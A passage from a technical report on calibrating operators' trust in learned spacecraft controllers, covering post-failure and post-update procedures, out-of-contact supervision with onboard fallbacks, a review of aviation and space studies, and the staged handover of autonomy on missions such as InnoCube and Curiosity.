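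Webb and Hunt recommend agreeing before a mission when control should pass to people. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as how often people intervene. Afterwards, the team would simulate what would have happened if it had acted differently. The framework also includes dampening, which means lowering trust that is too high.

This approach suits a satellite because the operator can change the task even when she can't improve the controller. However, the full framework is still a proposal. One of its suggested measures comes from an experiment with 22 people, in which changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched a robot's. That measure is useless for someone supervising a satellite from a desk. A team also has to check "enough trust" against test results, because an operator can easily trust a bad controller.

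### When influencing trust becomes manipulation

Some methods for raising trust would work equally well for a controller that doesn't deserve trust. Webb and Hunt cite an experiment in which what people were told beforehand affected how trustworthy they found an AI chatbot. They see this priming as a way to prepare a team, but a supplier could use it to sell a weak product. Apologies raise a similar concern, since the people most receptive to them may be those who already trust machines too readily.

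All displays influence trust, so that alone doesn't make a message objectionable. A useful test is whether the message would have been different if the controller had been worse. The network's success rate in bad light passes this test because it changes with the evidence. An apology such as "I'm sorry, I'll do better" usually fails because a worse controller would have given the same one.

A team can reduce the risk by having the people responsible for safety write the prompts, rather than those who benefit when operators use the network more. The prompts should recommend taking over as readily as leaving the network on, and operators should know what triggers each prompt. The team should judge the prompts by the decisions operators then make, because judging them by a rise in trust would favor flattering prompts.

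Data about operators' trust also needs protection from use in staff appraisals. If managers judge operators by records of their checks and interventions, operators may open telemetry pages just to look attentive, and the records would then be useless for detecting complacency.

### What to do after an unexpected failure

A named test engineer should own the reliability table, and someone from operations should approve each change. After an unexpected failure, the team can follow these steps:

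1. **Make the satellite safe.** The operator switches to the tested backup or a safe orbit. Until engineers know how far the problem extends, she uses the network only where a failure would be cheap.
2. **Look for the cause.** Engineers save the flight data and rerun the pass. If the simulator reproduces the failure, they search for other conditions that trigger it. If it doesn't, they treat its results with suspicion wherever the missing cause could matter.
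3. **Update the table.** The test engineer adds the failed pass and marks the rows it affects. If a part has worn out or changed, the old results for those rows no longer count.
4. **Brief every operator before her next shift.** The shift lead explains what happened, what the engineers know and don't know, which rows changed, and which controller to use in each.
5. **Practise.** Operators work through the failure and several variations in the simulator, and take over in time. They also practise a similar pass on which the network does well, so that they don't learn to distrust it everywhere.
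6. **Check the correction.** Operators estimate the chance of success in the affected rows and in a few others. The team compares their answers with the new table and reviews their interventions over the following weeks.

The briefing should go out even if the cause is still unknown. Without it, operators will rely on rumours, and each may draw a different conclusion from the same failure.

### What to do after a software update

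An update can make an operator's experience misleading before any failure alerts her. Suppose engineers retrain the network, and its success rate in bad light rises from 20% to 80% while its rate with fast targets falls from 94% to 55%. The scripts succeed 60% of the time in both conditions. An operator who follows her old habits will now choose the less reliable controller in both.

How much evidence the team has to discard depends on what changed:

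| Change | Results to clear from the table | What operators practise again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | All results for the network | Passes on which the old and new networks behave differently |
| New limit in the safety filter | Results for any pass that the limit could affect | Passes close to the new limit |
| New scripted commands | The scripts' success rates | Taking over with the new scripts |
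| New screen layout | None, if the controllers are unchanged | Finding warnings and taking over |

Before the update goes live, engineers should run the old and new versions from the same starting states and list the passes where one succeeds and the other fails. The test engineer then fills the cleared rows with new results, leaves untested ones blank and labels the table with the version number. The operator's display should show the version number of the software in orbit, so she can check that the table matches it.

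Operators need the list of differences before their first pass with the new version. They can't tell from "improved performance" when to change their behaviour. For the example above, the briefing could read, "Use the network in bad light and the scripts for fast targets."

The new network should run first in shadow mode, then take over on passes where a failure would do little harm. The team should decide beforehand what result would make them return to the old version. They also need to keep the old version's table, because the operator will need those figures again if they switch back.

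## Decide which findings carry over to learned controllers in space

Most of the evidence on trust in automation comes from people who could watch the machine while it worked. Pilots sat in the aircraft, and participants in the robot and drone experiments had a continuously updated screen. An operator of the inspection satellite, however, may be out of radio contact when the network makes its riskiest manoeuvre. Her team has to decide whether each finding from aviation and robotics still applies.

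### Six questions to ask about a study

A team can compare the setting of any study with its own operation on six points:

- **Time to respond:** how long does a person have between the first sign of trouble and the damage?
- **Feedback:** how soon, and how often, does she learn how the system did?
- **Cues:** what can she see, hear or feel apart from the system's own reports?
- **Expertise:** how well does she know the task and the system?
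- **Type of failure:** does the system fail in ways that people recognise?
- **Takeover:** can she take control, and is the system safe if she simply stops it?

| | Cockpit automation | Ground robots | Satellite with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Seconds to minutes | Usually seconds | Seconds to minutes near a target, but the next contact may be hours away |
| Feedback | Continuous during the flight | Within seconds, or at the end of a run | At the next pass, or when the images arrive |
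| Cues | Instruments, motion, sound and the view outside | A camera picture or a direct view | Only the telemetry that the satellite sends |
| Expertise | Licensed pilots in the best studies | Often students or members of the public | Trained operators, few of whom have used a learned controller |
| Type of failure | Faulty sensors, bad weather data, surprising modes | Collisions, missed targets, getting stuck | Ordinary hardware faults, plus states outside the network's training |
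| Takeover | The pilot has the controls | Stopping is usually safe | Possible only in contact, and a stopped satellite keeps drifting |

A difference between two columns matters only if the finding depends on it. People watch automation less when it rarely fails and they have other work. That doesn't depend on feeling the aircraft move, so the lack of motion cues on the ground is no reason to doubt the finding there. But the pilots who flew better with a confidence display in icing conditions could look at the display and change what they were doing within seconds. The result doesn't apply as it stands to an operator who can't do that.

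### Twelve minutes of contact, fifteen minutes of flight

InnoCube, the small satellite that carried the LeLaR controller, illustrates the last row of the table. In the early tests, operators could command the controller only while the satellite was passing over a ground station. Djebko and colleagues report that these passes lasted at most about 12 minutes. That was long enough for the test on 30 October 2025, when the network took 114 seconds to turn the satellite to its target and then held it there for more than four and a half minutes. But another planned test, in which the network would also have managed the momentum stored in the reaction wheels, needed more than 2,000 seconds, nearly three times the longest pass, and the team went ahead with only the part of the network that drives the wheels.

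Later the satellite could run a stored list of commands without anyone in contact. The team capped these runs at 15 minutes, for safety and to save power. Even an operator who started a 15-minute run at the beginning of the longest pass would have missed the last three minutes. At minute 12 she would have had to decide whether to stop the run or let it finish unwatched. For a run between passes, she would have had to make every decision beforehand.

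This can change which controller she should use, even if her trust in the network stays the same. Suppose the network fails on one run in ten, a failure costs 20, and stopping a failing run costs 1. Scripted commands also cost 1 and always work. (The numbers are invented, and for now they ignore good runs that someone stops by mistake.)

| Who flies, and who can stop the run | Failing runs stopped in time | Average cost per run |
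|---|---|---|
| Network, with the operator in contact | 8 of 10 | 0.48 |
| Network, out of contact, no safeguard | None | 2.00 |
| Network, out of contact, with an onboard fallback | 9 of 10 | 0.29 |
| Scripted commands | Not needed | 1.00 |

The network is a better choice than the scripts if the operator is watching or the satellite can stop the run itself. Otherwise, the scripts are better. If wrongly stopping a good run also counts as a loss of 1, the satellite's fallback would have to stop nearly four in five good runs before the scripts became the better choice.

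Much of the advice on displays and takeover assumes a live link. Out of contact, a team has to replace it:

| Advice for live supervision | Why it fails out of contact | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the current chance of failure | Nobody sees it | A forecast for the whole run, which the operator reads before she approves it |
| Warn the operator near a limit | The warning arrives after the event | An onboard rule that ends the run, and a stored record of what triggered it |
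| Let her take over | Her commands can't reach the satellite | A tested fallback that needs no commands |
| Explain what the network is doing | She can't use the explanation in time | A replay at the next pass, before she approves another run |

InnoCube had most of these replacements. Before a run, operators could set limits by command, such as a top speed for each reaction wheel, which also limits how fast a faulty controller could spin the satellite. A separate monitor compared the telemetry with the limits and would have switched the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second. The satellite would then have stayed idle, with its wheels off, until an operator reset it.

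Idling is a good fallback for InnoCube because the satellite has solar panels on every long side and gains power even while it tumbles. Idling would be a bad fallback for the inspection satellite. If that satellite is 50 metres from its target and closing at 0.1 metres a second, it will collide in a little over eight minutes if it idles, well within a 15-minute run. Its fallback has to steer it away, for instance into the closed path around the target that the STARS team developed.

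Reviewing recordings also has weaknesses. InnoCube's published flight data has one sample every two seconds, but the network issued a command every second, so about half of the control cycles have no sample. The team did make the data easy to read by defining every target orientation as the same four numbers, so anyone looking at the raw telemetry could quickly see whether the satellite had reached its target.

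People can also review data and still miss the error. In one experiment in Buchner's thesis, 12 participants worked with simulated systems that classified satellite images by whether they showed troop movements. The systems were right 75.6% of the time on average. Participants could check each classification against two images and a record of lost data, and did so in 6,527 of 6,912 cases. Their decisions were right 78.8% of the time, only about three percentage points more often than the systems. An operator who has opened every recording hasn't necessarily caught the failures, so a team should sometimes slip in a recording with a known fault and see whether anyone finds it.

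### Delay, and crews on board

A long communication delay causes a different problem from a gap in contact. The operator may receive every reading, but each one describes the past, and her command takes just as long to travel back. If d is the one-way delay and r is the time she needs to decide, a warning helps only if it comes early enough:

warning time > 2d + r

On the most generous reading, the Sun-avoidance flight gave 350 seconds of warning. If the operator needs a minute to decide, the one-way delay can be at most 145 seconds. A signal takes a little over one second to reach the Moon and at least three minutes to reach Mars. With continuous contact, an operator could therefore supervise a spacecraft near the Moon with much the same displays as one near Earth, but at Mars the same warning would always come too late.

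On a crewed mission, someone is close enough to see the system and take over without delay. In this respect a crew is more like pilots than like ground operators, so cockpit findings should carry over to it more easily. Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023) drew on this likeness in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming requirements*. They compared single-pilot airliners with crewed missions beyond low Earth orbit, and derived common requirements for roles, interaction and training. They found that people preferred an autonomous teammate with human-like traits, such as conversation and social skills. That finding may be useful for designing an assistant that talks to a crew, but not for designing a thrust controller. Tokadlı and Dorneich also note that people's trust declines when a human-like system falls short of their expectations.

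Unlike pilots, space crews are a handful of people looking after many systems, and their communication with experts on the ground is delayed. This is why developers build assistants such as Daphne. *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) examines Daphne's effect on trust.

### Evidence gathered in space settings

A few studies deal with space operations directly. They differ in whether they involved real operators and whether the system had learned its behaviour from training.

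| Study | People | System | What the researchers collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marquez and colleagues | 31 people, most with little scheduling experience | A scheduling tool with fixed rules | Ratings of trust, workload and usability |
| Fitzgerald and colleagues | 7 or 8 Space Force operators and developers who test the system | Software that schedules ground telescopes | Interviews |
| Smith and colleagues | 5 space-robotics professionals, mostly managers | Various robots and spacecraft | Interviews |
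| Buchner, supervision | 45 people from around a university campus | A simulated inspection spacecraft | Performance, awareness, workload |
| Buchner, image checking | 12 people | Simulated classifiers with preset reliability | Decisions, eye movements, trust |
| Djebko and colleagues | None studied | A learned controller in orbit | Flight data |

None of them put real operators in charge of a learned spacecraft controller and measured what the operators did.

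Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, tested a NASA scheduling tool called Playbook. A large team on the ground currently writes astronauts' timetables, and Playbook would let astronauts arrange their own. A user drags activities onto a timeline, and the tool marks rule violations in red. Participants each worked through nine schedules and then rated their trust in the tool at 5.94 out of 7 on average. Those who found it more usable also trusted it more, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.69 for different aspects of usability. Trust did not correlate significantly with workload, experience or a general tendency to trust machines.

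The researchers suggest that very user-friendly features could help calibrate trust, but their data are, if anything, evidence against this. The tool was equally reliable for everyone, so the differences in trust can't reflect differences in reliability. If ease of use made people trust the tool more, it could also make them trust a tool that was often wrong. Part of the correlation between usability and trust may come from overlapping questions, because the usability questionnaire includes a score for dependability. The tool never failed, so the study didn't measure trust after a failure.

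Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, interviewed people who run or test the US Space Force's telescopes. (The text mentions eight interviewees, but a table lists seven, with between nine months and 40 years of experience.) The interviews were about MACHINA, software that turns a goal, such as keeping track of an object, into a schedule for telescopes around the world. Operators wanted to preview a schedule before it ran, see the reasons for it, and check which past observations had succeeded. They also wanted to set their own alerts, because missed observations are routine and only some matter. They insisted on deciding the priorities themselves, and one said, "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself".

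The interviews are more relevant than most experiments because real operators are describing their own work. But people can ask for a feature that doesn't help them. Errors also matter less in telescope scheduling than in flying near another spacecraft, since a missed observation can often be made later.

*Robot, Take the Joystick*, by Smith, Mott and Williams, reports interviews conducted in November 2023 with five professionals from five aerospace companies. Most worked in project management or executive roles, and one had been a spacecraft operator. Several worried more about the person than about the machine. One didn't want operators "grabbing the stick" and burning all the propellant. Another's company had added an abort command to make people trust the system, although using it at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. The sample is tiny, and one researcher coded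 all the transcripts, so the interviews are more useful as a source of cases to test than as a picture of the industry.

Buchner's supervision experiment most closely resembles the inspection satellite. Participants guided a spacecraft around a tumbling, dead satellite, choosing one of three moments to fire the thrusters. They could also abort, or switch on a light that improved the sensor but drained the battery. A simulator designed for real missions produced the orbits. The three-dimensional view improved scores only in the hardest scenarios, and the numbers of successes, aborts and collisions didn't differ significantly between displays.

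The simulation ran 15 times faster than real time to fit into a laboratory session, so thruster firings that would have been 15 minutes apart came one minute apart. Participants also got feedback on their performance after every trial. Satellite operators wait much longer and get feedback less often. The finding about three-dimensional views could still apply to them, because an orbit is just as hard to picture at any speed. The experiment can't show how well people stay alert, because participants didn't have time to get bored.

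### Seven findings judged

In the verdicts below, "well supported" means the effect appears in several settings and doesn't depend on anything that changes in space. "Usable with changes" means the reason behind the finding still holds, but a team has to change the timing or the content. "Untested" means nobody has published a relevant test with operators.

| Finding | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
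| A failure lowers trust more than a success raises it | Well supported | It concerns how people learn from any system |
| People with other work check reliable automation less | Well supported | Satellite operators have other work too |
| Confidence displays improve decisions | Usable with changes | The operator needs the figure before the run |
| Three-level transparency improves decisions | Usable with changes | The network has no readable reasons to show |
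| Warnings near the controller's limits help operators | Untested | No operator has acted on one in orbit |
| Directability improves results | Untested, apart from a command to stop | No published trials with operators |
| Training improves supervision | Usable with changes | Operators must also practise planning and review |

**Asymmetric effects of failure.** A team can expect failures to lower trust more than successes raise it, but can't rely on the size of the difference. The effect has been found with simulated industrial plants, drones and robots, and it depends more on the person than on the machine. The main doubt is whether it works the same way when results arrive together, since a satellite operator may receive seven at once. Guo and Yang's model treats such a batch like any other sequence, but people may remember it by its one failure. The F-16 pilots also blamed hardware when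 something went wrong, so a failure may not always lower trust in the controller.

**Complacency** affects experienced pilots as well as students, and it occurs when faults are rare. Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors for Space Operators*, name it as a risk for people who move from controlling a space system to monitoring it. They also say that monotonous, partly automated work is especially tiring and that alertness dips between about three and five in the morning, when satellites still need watching. But their evidence comes from air traffic control and other watch-keeping jobs, and they report no measurements of satellite operators.

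Complacency sets in when automation is reliable. Buchner's image checkers reviewed 94% of cases despite having a second task, but their systems were wrong about a quarter of the time, so they are not a counterexample. A better objection to applying the finding to spacecraft is that nobody can watch a satellite that is out of contact, so lapses in watching do no harm then. But the same habit can reappear elsewhere, for example when an operator approves the fortieth run without reading its limits.

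**Confidence displays.** The icing experiment used experienced pilots, and the Daphne study found that detail helped most when a diagnosis was uncertain. For a run of manoeuvres out of contact, the displayed probability has to cover the whole run. If each of seven manoeuvres has a 2% chance of failure and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 13%. An operator who saw only "2%" could approve a run she would have refused had she seen 13%.

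This verdict is arguably too generous, because no team has published enough flights of a learned controller to check the estimate on such a display. Until one does, the estimate comes from a simulator, and the display should label it that way.

**Three-level transparency.** The operators whom Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed asked for information at all three levels: the system's actions, its reasons and the expected results. Boyer and colleagues have compared types of explanation in a task modelled on spaceflight. For a learned controller, a simulator can supply the network's expected actions and results before a run, but its reasons are harder to supply. The agents in the experiments with unmanned vehicles had reasons to display, which a network may lack, so explanations of why a network acts are better described as untested.

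**Limit warnings.** Warnings that a network has entered unfamiliar conditions are still untested. AFRL's watchdog has made one encouraging forecast, and no operator had to act on it. Spacecraft teams have always used alarms on temperature, voltage and rotation, but that track record doesn't carry over, because those alarms compare a reading with a fixed limit and an operator can check them. A satellite can still use fixed limits to end a run by itself, as InnoCube would have done.

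**Directability.** DART is a strong argument for a command to stop and back away. The evidence for finer controls, such as ranking constraints or choosing between networks, comes from six dispatchers and pilots who used preset plays and sliders. The Space Force interviews show that operators want to set priorities, but not that missions go better when they do. Operators already direct every spacecraft by changing its goals and limits, and do it well, which is an argument against this verdict. However, they have mostly done so with software whose response to a new limit engineers could work out by reading the code, whereas engineers have to test a network to find out how it responds.

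**Training.** Practice with failures and takeovers should help satellite operators as it helps pilots, but runs out of contact require practice in different skills. An operator has to choose limits, decide whether to approve a run, and recover a satellite that has shut its controller off. Buchner's follow-up gives a reason for caution when choosing training equipment. All 45 participants came back on another day and used the traditional display. Those who had trained in virtual reality understood the situation better than those who had trained on the traditional display. In the hard scenarios, however, the virtual reality group scored no better than the traditional display group, and worse than people who had trained with a three-dimensional view on an ordinary screen.

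Those results come from one day's practice by people, most of whom weren't operators. Real training for complex missions takes months, and the differences could vanish or grow in that time. A team should therefore judge a simulator by how well people later perform on the display they will actually use.

### How earlier missions handed over authority

Spacecraft teams have rarely had studies to settle such questions in advance. They have given autonomous systems authority gradually and kept the ability to take it back.

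In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent plan and run activities on the probe Deep Space 1. It stalled during its first run and failed to switch off the engine as planned. Engineers took back control, traced the fault to a timing error, and gave the program a shorter second run, which it completed. The failure did little harm because they had limited the experiment to a few days in a quiet part of the mission.

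Mars rover teams have handed over authority gradually. Curiosity landed in August 2012, and a year later its team first let it choose its own way over ground they couldn't see. The drivers picked the end point and planned the part of the route they could see in the rover's pictures. The rover worked out only the hidden stretch in between, about 10 metres of a 43-metre drive. Later, the team let it pick rocks for its laser to analyse before anyone on Earth had seen the pictures, but scientists still defined what kind of rock to look for. The telescope operators asked for the same division of labour, in which people set the priorities and the software works out the details.

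Orbital Express, a 2007 demonstration of one spacecraft servicing another, is closer to the inspection satellite. In early operations the spacecraft paused at set points for approval from the ground, and in later ones it completed more of the sequence without stopping for it.

InnoCube's team similarly relaxed its limits in stages. They first capped two of the reaction wheels at 1,000 revolutions a minute and the third at 500, then raised the caps to 1,500 and 700. They also doubled the permitted torque, and they flew the network live before letting it run unsupervised.

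Introducing autonomy in stages has drawbacks. One person interviewed by Smith and colleagues planned to fly a first mission mostly by hand and use its data to build autonomy for the next. That works only if there is a next mission, and the interviewees were reluctant to pay for autonomy that made a mission more expensive. A single team also sees few failures, so *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* calls for operators to document anomalies better and share them, and for a safe environment in which to test autonomous systems.

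Unlike a learned controller, Remote Agent and the rovers' driving software followed methods that engineers had written, so a team could often tell from the code how far a success in one place would carry over to another. A network's success at 150 metres from a target is weaker evidence that it will succeed at 50 metres.

For the inspection satellite, the team can use the transfer table to plan the stages, changing one condition at a time:

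1. The network flies far from the target, in contact, in runs that fit inside one pass.
2. It flies far from the target, out of contact, with the onboard fallback switched on.
3. It flies close to the target, but again only in contact.
4. It flies close to the target and out of contact.

If the team moved straight from stage 1 to stage 4 and the run failed, they wouldn't know whether the distance or the lack of supervision caused the failure. They should also decide beforehand how many clean runs each promotion requires. Requiring a failure rate below 5%, for example, means 59 clean runs in a row, or about a month of flying at two runs a day.
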